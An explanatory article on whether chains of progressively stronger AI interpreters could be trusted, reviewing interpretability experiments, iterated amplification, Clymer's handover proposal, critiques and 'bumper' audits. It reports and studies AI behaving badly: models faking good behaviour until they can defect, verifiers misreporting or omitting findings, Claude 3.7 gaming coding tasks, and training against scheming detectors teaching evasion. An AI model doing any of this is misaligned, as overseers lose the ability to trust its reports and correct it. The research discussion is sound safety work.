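# Bootstrapping trust in AI interpreters through chains of weaker verified models

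## What is an AI interpreter, and why would a weaker model vouch for it?

An AI interpreter is a model that explains in words what is happening inside another model, called the target model. Researchers build interpreters because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, learn strategies in training that no engineer wrote, and they come with no readable account of how they reach their outputs. With a good interpreter, people could ask whether a target model has a hidden goal and get an answer in English. But the interpreter is usually a large neural network too, so people have to decide whether to believe it. One proposal is to build that trust in steps. People first check a weak interpreter, which then helps check a stronger one, and so on up to an interpreter that can explain the most capable models.

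### Looking inside a model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. Activations hold what the network has computed about the text so far, but a single number rarely represents one thing. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the network's activity that match something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "rhymes with 'grab it'". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku through a substitute network with 30 million features.

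An active feature might be a by-product that the model never uses. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change the activation and observe the effect on the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones, the answer became "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step of identifying the state.

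This work is slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the result, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Interpreters are an attempt to remove that labour.

### What goes in and what comes out

An interpreter takes activations from the target model, and in some cases a question, and produces text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) defines an explanation as something that helps answer questions about what information from the input a model's internal state contains and how that information influences the output. An explanation can correctly identify the information but be wrong about its influence.

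In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained interpreters of the kind that answers questions. In their opening example, the target model has learned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. The researchers copy its activations into the interpreter's prompt and ask about the secret, and the interpreter answers "tree".

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a longer example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". They took the activation at the line break, before the second line had begun, and fed it to their interpreter. The interpreter produced several short paragraphs describing a playful verse, probably about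 a rabbit, with "rabbit" as a likely closing word.

To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, changing every rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. A second model turned the original and edited explanations back into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the target model's own activation at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, making the couplet end in "mouse" or "house", which is decent evidence that the explanation had picked up something the target model was using. But the explanation also quoted a phrase about "my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the prompt.

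### Why reading the explanation is not enough

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can sound right and still be false. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not what the network did, and a reader couldn't tell this from the wording.

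Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Usefulness is not a valid test either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this display, even though the highlighting has no connection to the model's reasoning.

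The white jacket is easy to catch because anyone can compare it with the prompt, but there is no such text to check a claim about what the target model was computing. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, does not call even a wild explanation false. If the input was a baking recipe and the interpreter's output is about dogs, the explanation is probably wrong about the underlying computation, but nobody can rule it out. Specific false claims presented as readings of the target model are called confabulations.

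Researchers fall back on indirect measures of faithfulness. These measures rest on different assumptions and can disagree, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that one popular automatic score often stays the same when a true claim is changed to a false one. Perfect faithfulness is probably the wrong target, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and must lose something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Anyone who has to accept or reject an interpreter needs to decide how faithful is enough.

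### The dilemma

A very capable target model seems to need a very capable interpreter, which is about as hard to check as the target. The interpreter for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, started as a copy of Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreters are black boxes that give answers without showing the reasoning behind them, and that they often answer when confidence is low because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) adds a theoretical argument. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and concludes that explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights, even with perfect communication and no conflict of interest. This result is about an abstract model and is not a measurement of interpreters.

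The alternatives are to use an interpreter simple enough for people to check, or to use none and do more of the work by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their tools gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A simple interpreter may lack the concepts needed to describe what a much stronger model is doing.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues illustrate both problems in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025). They trained a target model on biographies of invented people, then used two existing interpretation methods to read those people's attributes from its activations. The interpreters had not been trained on the biographies, and they scored zero on all six attributes, from country of origin to favourite board game. The researchers then trained the interpreter on the biographies instead of the target. A faithful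 interpreter should have scored zero, since the target's activations held nothing about these people to read. Instead, the answers matched the biographies between 12 and 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and the attribute, because the interpreter was presenting information from its own training as if it came from the target.

These models had about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment also varied what the interpreter knew, not its general ability, so it bears on the dilemma only indirectly. Karvonen and colleagues scored above zero on their own version of the test, which used different personas and more varied training for the interpreter. They reached about 14 percent with open models, compared with about 5 percent without the more varied training, and 35 percent with Claude Haiku 3.5.

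### The chain in the abstract

A chain tries to avoid the dilemma by never asking anyone to check something far beyond their abilities. People are step 0, and interpreters 1 to *n* follow in order of increasing strength. Interpreter 1 is weak enough for people to check, and interpreter *n* is strong enough to explain the target model. The participant at step *k* − 1 is the verifier of interpreter *k* and decides whether its explanations should be relied on. Once accepted, interpreter *k* becomes the verifier of interpreter *k* + 1.

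The hope is that the gap at each step is small enough for the weaker side to judge the stronger, even though the gap from step 0 to step *n* is too large. A LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* includes a small version of this idea: if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they might use that part as a trusted overseer while working on the rest. It also raises the difficulty of showing that the remaining 0.1 percent contains nothing important.

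Some links may also have an anchor, a check whose right answer people know without relying on any model in the chain. One example is a test for a secret that engineers planted in a target model.

### What "validated by its predecessor" can mean

The phrase covers three different activities. Current research contains something like each of them, but none of the examples below is part of a real chain of verified models.

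The predecessor may grade the successor's explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's lightweight line of models, pick out checkable claims in the Opus 4.6 interpreter's explanations and judge whether the input text supported them. The grader made some mistakes, and it judged only claims about the text, not claims about the target's reasoning. A different grader decided whether an explanation showed the target suspecting that it was being tested. Two of the researchers marked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with that grader 97 percent of the time. This is a useful check that the grader reads explanations as people do, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were true.

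The predecessor may also supply the successor's training signal. Before the main training of their interpreters, the same team trained them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. Opus 4.5 saw only the text and none of the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations might contain. The interpreters kept the summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, through all the later training, even though the researchers did not reward it. If a predecessor can pass on its style this way, it might also pass on its habitual errors. Training a successor does not check it, so somebody still has to find out what it learned.

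Or the predecessor may inspect the successor's internals, treating the new interpreter as a target model. The Taboo experiment comes closest to this. In it, one model read the activations of another that was withholding a secret word. Across 20 such models, Karvonen and colleagues recovered the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model. However, their interpreter and its targets came from the same base model. In a chain, the inspector would be weaker than its target, so inspection brings back the original problem on a smaller scale.

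Whichever activity a chain relies on, the verifier must be competent enough to detect the errors that matter and honest enough to report them. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* gives the example of someone who cannot judge a chess move and so must trust both the player's skill and the player's motives. Evidence of competence or honesty is poor evidence of the other, because a model that scores well on test cases could still report selectively elsewhere. A chain needs both at every step, but past the first link people mostly see only the verdicts, and a mistaken approval doesn't show whether the verifier missed the fault or found it and didn't report it.

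### A chain of three steps

Suppose a company wants to know whether its most capable model has a hidden goal.

Engineers begin with small models and train a secret into each, such as a word the model must never say. Interpreter 1 reads the models' activations and describes what it finds. Because the engineers planted the secrets, they can check whether its descriptions are right. They also intervene on the features it describes to see whether those features affect the output. Interpreter 1 does well on these tests, so the engineers accept it.

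Interpreter 2 is larger and explains mid-sized models. Its explanations are too numerous and complex for the engineers to follow, so Interpreter 1 grades them and flags claims that conflict with its own interpretation of the same activations. The engineers check a few dozen of the flagged claims, find nothing alarming, and accept Interpreter 2 as well.

Interpreter 2 then grades Interpreter 3, which reads the company's most capable model. By now the engineers can't follow the explanations or the reasons for the grades. Interpreter 2 approves Interpreter 3, and Interpreter 3 reports that the model has no hidden goal.

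The engineers established for themselves that Interpreter 1 worked on small models with planted secrets, and they examined a few dozen cases at the second link. The rest of their trust in the chain depends on Interpreters 1 and 2 having judged well on material harder than anything in their own tests, and on neither having misreported its findings. Suppose Interpreter 1 approves any explanation of addition that mentions carrying the 1, the method taught in textbooks. Interpreter 2 gives such explanations, passes, and then holds Interpreter 3 to the same standard. All three interpreters then agree on the same wrong account of how the company's model adds. More agreement among them would not reveal the mistake, but intervening on that model's own activations might.

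## How is trust meant to pass from one generation to the next?

The company in the last example relied on what mathematicians call induction. To prove a statement about every whole number, a mathematician shows that it holds for the first number (the base case) and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next (the step). In a chain of interpreters, the base case is that people can tell whether Interpreter 1 is trustworthy. The step is that a trustworthy interpreter will accept only a trustworthy successor. If both are true, every interpreter accepted into the chain is trustworthy, however long the chain is.

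Researchers have proposed inductions of this kind for about a decade. Most concern AI agents that do research or answer questions in general, with interpretability as one of the overseer's tools. They need some adjustment to apply to interpreters, and it matters most which property the inductive step preserves. A model can keep its good intentions from one generation to the next and still give false explanations because the work has become too hard for it.

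### Many weak overseers for one strong agent

The best-known version is iterated amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed. It starts with a person and a weak AI assistant that answers questions roughly as the person would. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to many copies of the assistant and combines the answers. This step, called amplification, lets the team answer questions that no member could answer alone. In the next step, called distillation, engineers train a single new model to reproduce the team's answers, so that each answer takes much less work to produce. The new model then replaces the assistant, and the cycle repeats.

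The base case is a well-meaning person with an assistant weak enough for that person to check. Christiano wants each later system to keep trying to help the person, which concerns its aims, not its accuracy. At each step, a team of well-meaning assistants under a well-meaning person has to be well-meaning as a whole, and a model that learns from the team has to pick up the team's aims along with its answers. This is attractive for a chain of verifiers because the team of copies of the assistant overseeing each new model is supposed to be at least as strong as that model, even though each copy is weaker.

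However, an overseer more capable than the new model can still lack a fact it needs to judge the model's output. Suppose the team asks the model for an original short story and grades the result. The model can easily copy a story from an obscure magazine, but the team can only detect the copying if it knows the magazine. Christiano used the term "informed oversight" for the problem of giving the overseer any information the model has that bears on the quality of its output. This requires access to the model's internals as well as its answers.

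This is very close to the job of an interpreter. Iterated amplification therefore needs interpretability, because the second half of the step can fail without it. But the induction assumes that overseers can read activations reliably, and shows only how trust in agents might grow from there. Anyone proposing a chain of interpreters has to explain where that reliability comes from.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave the tools a more explicit role in a 2020 comparison of eleven safety proposals. In several of them, an amplified team uses transparency tools (any methods for looking inside a model) to supervise the next model during its training. In one variant, the team inspects the model at intervals for signs of deception. In another, the team looks for kinds of situations in which the model would behave unacceptably, and the training penalises the model for that behaviour.

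The base case in these versions is a model too simple to deceive anybody. The inductive step is that at each inspection the team catches deception as it begins, before the model is capable enough to hide it. The team is mostly copies of the model it is inspecting, so if deception takes hold between two inspections, the inspectors may be deceptive too. The tools also have to improve as fast as the models, and the induction gives no reason to expect that they will.

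### The automated researcher

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team around a related idea in 2023. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a Transformer article on automated safety research, quotes the team's aim as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed aligning one system at about the human level and having it work on aligning stronger ones. They also planned to automate the search for problematic internals and to test whether their methods caught deliberately misaligned models.

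The team has since collapsed, but Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, still defends the approach. According to Transformer, he thinks nobody is ready to align systems smarter than people, but that it is much easier to build a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust to do this research more than they trust themselves.

Viewed as an induction, this plan mostly covers the base case. People check an AI researcher of their own level, which is at least conceivable, and the researcher then has to work out the inductive step. Joe Carlsmith, who works on the guiding document for Claude's character at Anthropic, points out that AI systems able to help much with safety would also be able to do great damage. Even the base case would therefore require a good deal of alignment before developers could safely use these systems to get more.

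### Clymer's small steps

Josh Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, examines this handover of trust in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He considers a company to have passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight has little effect on safety. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, the person who clicks "approve" isn't really checking them.

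Clymer considers three ways developers could hand over to an AI system. They could ask it to create safe superintelligence outright, to build only a more capable successor that takes over from there, or to advise them on whether to trust it with either job. Of the three, only building a successor creates a chain.

He compares the handover with keeping human overseers, who sometimes leak secrets, make mistakes or collude. He argues that a handover improves safety if the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. He expects capability to be fairly easy to test. Developers could, for example, remove a year of safety research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover it. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because it means that a model's behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use in every respect that matters for safety.

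A test resembling the whole job would be strong evidence that the agents are safe, but the job may amount to years of human work. Clymer therefore argues by induction. In the base case, the agents start out behaving as safely as human researchers. Safe behavior includes trying to stay safe, so the agents question each other and use tools to read each other's internals. Clymer also requires that they fail in different circumstances, since otherwise one persuasive idea could win over every copy and leave none to object. The inductive step is that if the agents have maintained their safety as well as people would have up to one moment, they will continue to do so at the next.

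The property meant to pass from one generation to the next is that the agents look after safety as well as human overseers would. Clymer accepts that this relative standard may not be enough, since safety might fail under human overseers too. The standard is even weaker for interpreters. After the first few links, people can hardly judge the explanations, so an interpreter could match human performance and still be wrong most of the time. A chain of interpreters needs explanations that are faithful enough for their use, and matching human performance does not ensure that.

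In the discussion under the essay, Clymer gives a more concrete version. Developers create an AI that faithfully simulates an expert working for three months. Copies of it then work together to create and check a simulation of the same expert working for six months, and so on to a year, two years and eventually decades. Each generation is tested on work only slightly different from what it will do next. With so small a difference, he argues, the main reason for a well-behaved model to change suddenly would be that it had been faking good behavior. The central task is then to detect a model that behaves well under testing but plans to defect once it has the job of building its successor. He hopes the successors would also correct smaller errors before these accumulate.

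Clymer has a fallback that doesn't assume good intentions. Developers can arrange the agents so that they monitor one another, and keep testing whether the monitoring works. Each test has to show that the arrangement is strong enough to force an honest test at the next step, so each generation passes on working monitoring. In one arrangement, the agents mix artificial attacks with real work so that the monitor can't tell them from real attacks. Four models would have to stop doing their jobs at about the same time for the system to fail unnoticed. He considers this brittle and wants it only as a second layer of defence.

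An interpreter chain could use the same technique by mixing false explanations with genuine ones to test whether the verifier still rejects the false ones. This only works if someone outside the chain knows which explanations are false.

Clymer also suggests that people could audit a large body of AI research by sampling it, provided that each claim can be checked on its own from its evidence and stated assumptions. Some interpreter claims meet this condition, such as "this activation represents Texas", but "this model has no hidden goal" does not, because it covers everything the interpreter didn't mention. Clymer distinguishes sabotage by falsehood from sabotage by omission, and a reader who samples only what an interpreter wrote would have trouble finding omissions.

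A handover can also be partial. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes developers deferring fully to AIs on some tasks while keeping controls on the rest, and predicts that this will matter well before full deference. Developers who trusted a chain of interpreters would be deferring on a single task, reading a model's internals, but they would use the readings to decide how far to trust the model on everything else.

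### Can poor judges produce a good one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the discussion of Clymer's essay that the scheme begins with people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones, and asked how they would end up with an AI whose arguments they can justifiably trust. He granted that if people can check whether a problem has been solved, they can often train a model to solve it. But the training rewards any answer that gets past the checker, including those that exploit the checker's flaws.

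Yudkowsky imagines that in 2020 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would honestly say whether social conformity had led the foundation to expect human-level AI around 2050. The foundation may train the AI only on the foundation's own writing. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, its judges give the prize to somebody who says that the risk from AI is even smaller than the foundation thinks. Yudkowsky sees no way to use those judges' approval to train an AI with better views than theirs.

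Clymer agrees that training a model to say what its graders like to hear would fail. He would instead train it to imitate how people improve their views. Developers would check how the model responds to new evidence, and if it changes its mind as the most reasonable people do, they could let it think for much longer than any person has time for.

This helps if people are better at judging single steps of reasoning than at judging conclusions, which is true for mathematical proofs but less clearly true for arguments about the future. The judges in Yudkowsky's example go wrong in how they weigh arguments, so they might well approve a reasoning process with the same fault. Current interpreters are also hard to grade this way, since those of Karvonen and colleagues give answers without showing any reasoning. But people checking an interpreter don't have to rely entirely on their own judgment.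 They can also test it with planted secrets or interventions on the target model, and the results can show that a grader is wrong. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest at the links in the chain where such tests are missing.

Yudkowsky also compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to a government. Clymer accepted the comparison but replaced "controlling" with "creating". Control, in this debate, means restricting a system's options so that it can't do harm even if it wants to. In Clymer's version, each generation would control its successor during tests on shorter tasks, then trust it to create the next one. This would extend trust to the end of the chain, but he doesn't claim that the people at the start could control the final models.

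Yudkowsky thinks the chain breaks at the start because a model capable of simulating him would already be dangerous. Clymer says he would not be surprised if early simulators turned dangerous by default, and that preventing this is most of what human researchers have to do. The two disagree about how hard the base case is, but both treat it as decisive, because taking small steps afterwards doesn't make up for a dangerous first model.

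### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Another commenter criticized how Clymer gets a stronger overseer out of weaker ones, and argued that ten experts with three months each are not equivalent to one expert with thirty months, or even six, because some work has to happen in order. Similarly, parallel processors can't speed up some computations much without an exponential amount of hardware. If the experts work one after another instead, each can pass on only what fits into the notes, which may not be enough for some problems.

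One could divide the work into pieces so small that the notes no longer matter, down to one logic gate per expert. But combining safe components doesn't generally produce a safe system, and the commenter adds that the same is true of interpretable components. As practical evidence, the commenter cites Ought, a research organisation that tried roughly this division of labour years earlier, and says it "did not work at all".

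This is a serious problem for the first half of Christiano's step. It also affects any chain in which copies of an interpreter divide up a large target model. Even if each copy explains one layer correctly, a goal that exists only in the interaction between layers could be missing from every report.

Clymer largely conceded the point about the mechanism. He wrote that he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss, and that he doesn't expect safety to scale efficiently that way. He expects people to train models smarter than themselves mainly on automatically generated tasks with checkable answers, plus some tasks that are hard to check. The early models would train their successors in much the same way until they found a better method. The commenter then asked, as Yudkowsky had, why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to uncheckable ones. For interpreters, the question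 is why success at finding planted secrets should carry over to finding goals that nobody planted.

A model can also fail at this point without any deceit. One commenter imagined a kind, well-behaved musician put in charge of the economy, with disastrous results. The musician's earlier kindness was real, but running an economy is a different task. Clymer replied that developers would separately have to show that the models have the skills of top human experts, and that models which follow instructions needn't settle new moral questions in high-stakes settings. That reply doesn't resolve the main difficulty for an interpreter, because reading a much stronger model may itself be the new task, and developers have no experts at it to compare the interpreter with.

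### Dickens's case against the strategy

Michael Dickens (2025) rejects the strategy as a whole, without trying to identify which step would fail. He argues that AI companies plan to have AI solve alignment because they don't expect to solve it themselves. In his view, they therefore intend to use an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty, and accept that failure could be catastrophic. He compares them to a space agency that builds wooden rockets before the invention of metalworking and is encouraged by its progress from maple to oak. He has some sympathy for a company that says its plan is terrible but better than its competitors' plans. But he objects that the companies don't say this in their published plans, which makes it harder to coordinate on slowing down.

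He also doubts that companies would carry out the strategy even if it could work. They already employ many researchers with human-level intelligence and assign most of them to making AI more capable. He sees little reason to expect companies to divide the work differently once the researchers are AI systems. A commenter replied that a constant share might be enough, because if a company always spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment, the researchers doing that work become more capable as the problem becomes harder.

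Dickens's general argument is a rule of thumb about unfamiliar problems, so it applies equally to well-tested and careless chains, but it is still a fair point about the burden of proof. The inductions above are mostly lists of conditions under which trust would pass along, and few of those conditions have been shown to hold. His argument about resources applies directly to interpreters, because testing a link takes time and computing power that a company could use for the next model.

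### What to do when a check fails

An induction describes a chain in which every check succeeds, but a commenter on Clymer's essay asked what developers should do when they detect a model scheming, since training it not to trigger the detector may mostly teach it to scheme better. Clymer suggested using a second detection tool to check whether training against the first had removed the deception or only hidden it.

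Another commenter proposed using the detector only for validation, not for training. If it fires, developers discard the model and train a new one by a different method. Training against a detector directly adjusts the model to satisfy it, while using the detector only to accept or reject finished models puts much less pressure on them to evade it. Other commenters replied that repeated selection still exerts some pressure, and that detectors for scheming may be weak. The distinction between training and validation matters for an interpreter chain because a predecessor can be used both to train its successor and to judge it, as the previous section described.

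*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Sam Bowman, who works on safety at Anthropic, proposes this kind of trial and error as an alternative to the chain. The title compares safety checks to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model as well as they can, then audit it by several largely independent methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training to before the problem arose, and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release.

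Misalignment has to get past every bumper to go unnoticed, so the approach doesn't depend on each one working, as a chain depends on every link. Six checks that each miss half of all misaligned models would together miss one in 64 if their misses were independent, but if they all missed the same half, five of the six would add nothing. According to Anthropic's essay, about half a dozen well-built bumpers would probably be enough for systems around the level of human experts. It recommends testing the bumpers with models that researchers have designed to evade all of them.

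Bowman acknowledges that this approach means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. Each repetition also selects a little for models that evade the checks. He guesses, without measurements, that developers with an excellent, varied set of bumpers might go through the loop thousands of times without much harm, while with two or three bumpers a handful of repetitions could be too many. The essay gives a modest example from practice, in which evaluations of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 revealed that the model was gaming its coding tasks, and changes to the training partially fixed this.

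The bumpers don't entirely replace the chain either. Anthropic's essay predicts that they will become unreliable for systems well beyond human ability, which might evade the checks in ways no human tester would think of. The hope is that by then developers will have trustworthy AI researchers of about human level to continue the work. In effect, the bumpers would establish the base case of an induction. They could do the same for an interpreter chain, and could also be used at any later link where several checks don't depend on the same predecessor.

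### What laboratories do today

AI companies already use models in safety work, but with much less automation than these proposals involve. Transformer reports that before late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the internals of other models, read their written reasoning and spot attempts at misuse. Anthropic has also built auditing agents that design tests and investigate new models, though the agents have many limitations. The article places all of this on the lowest of four levels of automation, where people write the overall procedure and AI does some of the tasks.

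There is also no agreed test for moving up a level in the chain. The alignment researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently, and no consensus on what would be good enough. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems in its work that it had not flagged but identified immediately when asked. A verifier that did the same could let a bad explanation through even if it were able to reject it. Leike conceded in January that alignment is still "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman.

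These uses are still far from a chain of interpreters. An auditing agent investigates a new model within a procedure that people wrote. Late in a chain, people could no longer follow the explanations, and only the previous interpreter could judge whether a new one's report was true. No laboratory appears to have used one interpreter's verdict to decide whether to rely on a stronger one.

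## What can humans verify at the first link?

A chain can only start if people can tell whether the first interpreter is right. The closest evidence comes from language-model agents that run experiments on another network and explain in words what its parts do. Researchers have tested these agents on small networks whose workings they already knew or that experts had already studied.

### An agent against the experts

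*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that explains circuits, the sets of components in a network that together perform a particular task. Most of the components in these circuits are attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the position the model is processing. In the best-known example, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published analysis, some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from his name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end.

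The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1. It starts with a list of the circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and investigates one component at a time. It can look at which words a head attends to and which next words the head's output makes more likely. It can also replace that output with one from a different prompt and see how the prediction changes. After each round it writes down several hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then sorts the components into groups that seem to do the same job.

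The researchers used six published circuit analyses as an answer key. These covered tasks such as completing acronyms and remembering which object is in which box. For each of the agent's explanations, GPT-5 picked the closest match from the experts' descriptions for that circuit. The explanation counted as correct if the experts had given that description to the same component. This test is fairly generous, since each circuit had between two and seven descriptions to choose from, and a vague explanation could be matched to the right one.

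The researchers also gave Claude a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single pass. Both systems came reasonably close to the experts without consistently matching them, and designing its own experiments did not consistently improve the agent's results. Haklay and colleagues still consider the agent's method better, because it tests its hypotheses on new sentences and revises them. A comparison of final answers doesn't measure this, so an interpreter that made a good guess would score the same as one that had investigated the component.

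### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the agent's apparent errors were problems with the experts' descriptions. In Pythia-160M, a small model, experts had labelled one component a "previous token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of them.

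The box-tracking circuit has 40 heads labeled "value fetcher", which are supposed to find the correct object and copy it to the end. The researchers ran all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave the correct object their highest attention in more than half of the examples, and one did so in 2 percent.

These published labels can be partly right, because an attention head can do the labeled job on some inputs and something else on others. Grading against them could therefore penalize an interpreter for describing such a head accurately, and would reward one for repeating the label.

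Claude could have been repeating the published label. When the researchers asked it what it knew about the Mary and John circuit, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the groups of heads, their roles and their positions in the network. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. A reader could easily have missed Claude's prior knowledge, because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it did not know the published work, but it guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example.

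To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the real ones for the Mary and John circuit. Accuracy held up until the scrambled share passed about 70 percent, then fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain the performance, because scrambling should hardly matter if Claude were only reciting. Accuracy may have held up before that point because Claude filled gaps from memory, or because it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

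### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

The researchers propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged. They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads, one of the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ) and one of the weights that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

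distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's probabilities for the next word. A standard statistic, the silhouette score, then shows whether heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

On the five tasks tested, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, and the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the experts. This is encouraging because an interpreter can't raise its score by repeating a published grouping unless the swaps support it.

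However, the test checks only how the interpreter groups the heads, not how it describes them. An interpreter could group three heads correctly and describe all three wrongly without affecting its score. Swapping two heads between groups also has little effect on the score if they hardly matter on the test prompts, whatever those heads do on other prompts. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

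### Circuits whose program is known

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids faulty answer keys by using networks that implement programs people wrote. Software turns a short program into a network, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. The researchers can therefore read a component's true role from the program. For example, one program calculates, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The first component marks each "x" and the second averages the marks.

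The benchmark has 84 such circuits with 163 components. The researchers' agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis about it, then designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the test refutes it, the agent tries another, up to three in all. Two language models grade the written explanations, and the lower grade counts. The table gives the results for four underlying models. Human raters scored the test plans for a sample of 17 components.

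| Underlying model | Role label correct (of five labels) | Description score (0 to 1) | Overall task identified | Code ran without error | Test plan (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The agents were much better at choosing a broad label than at describing the mechanism. In the "x" example, one agent correctly reported that the second component calculates a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the positions containing "x". It attends to all earlier positions equally. Someone who looked only at the network's output would not notice the mistake.

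The models were better at proposing hypotheses than at testing them. On the same 17 components, the three strongest models averaged 1.94 out of 2 on whether their hypotheses followed from their own observations. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed, often because of ordinary programming errors. Such errors will probably become rarer as models improve.

Weak test plans are a more basic problem. In the "x" example, the agent planned to test the second component by disabling it and checking whether the running fraction changed. This could show that the component is needed, but it couldn't distinguish equal attention from a preference for "x". Many hypotheses will fit a given observation, so a good test has to rule out the close alternatives, and someone has to think of those alternatives first.

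People also found these plans hard to judge. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between two raters, both computer science graduate students, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters reached about 0.8 on whether a description was correct and 0.96 on whether the agent had identified the task. On whether a plan really tested its hypothesis, they reached only 0.46 in one sample and 0.37 in another. I think this is the most worrying result for the first link, because an ordinary target model has no program to consult, so people would have to rely on judging whether the experiments support the explanation.

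A correct answer doesn't show that the agent ran any experiments, either. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work without a prescribed procedure. It identified the overall task about 77 percent of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

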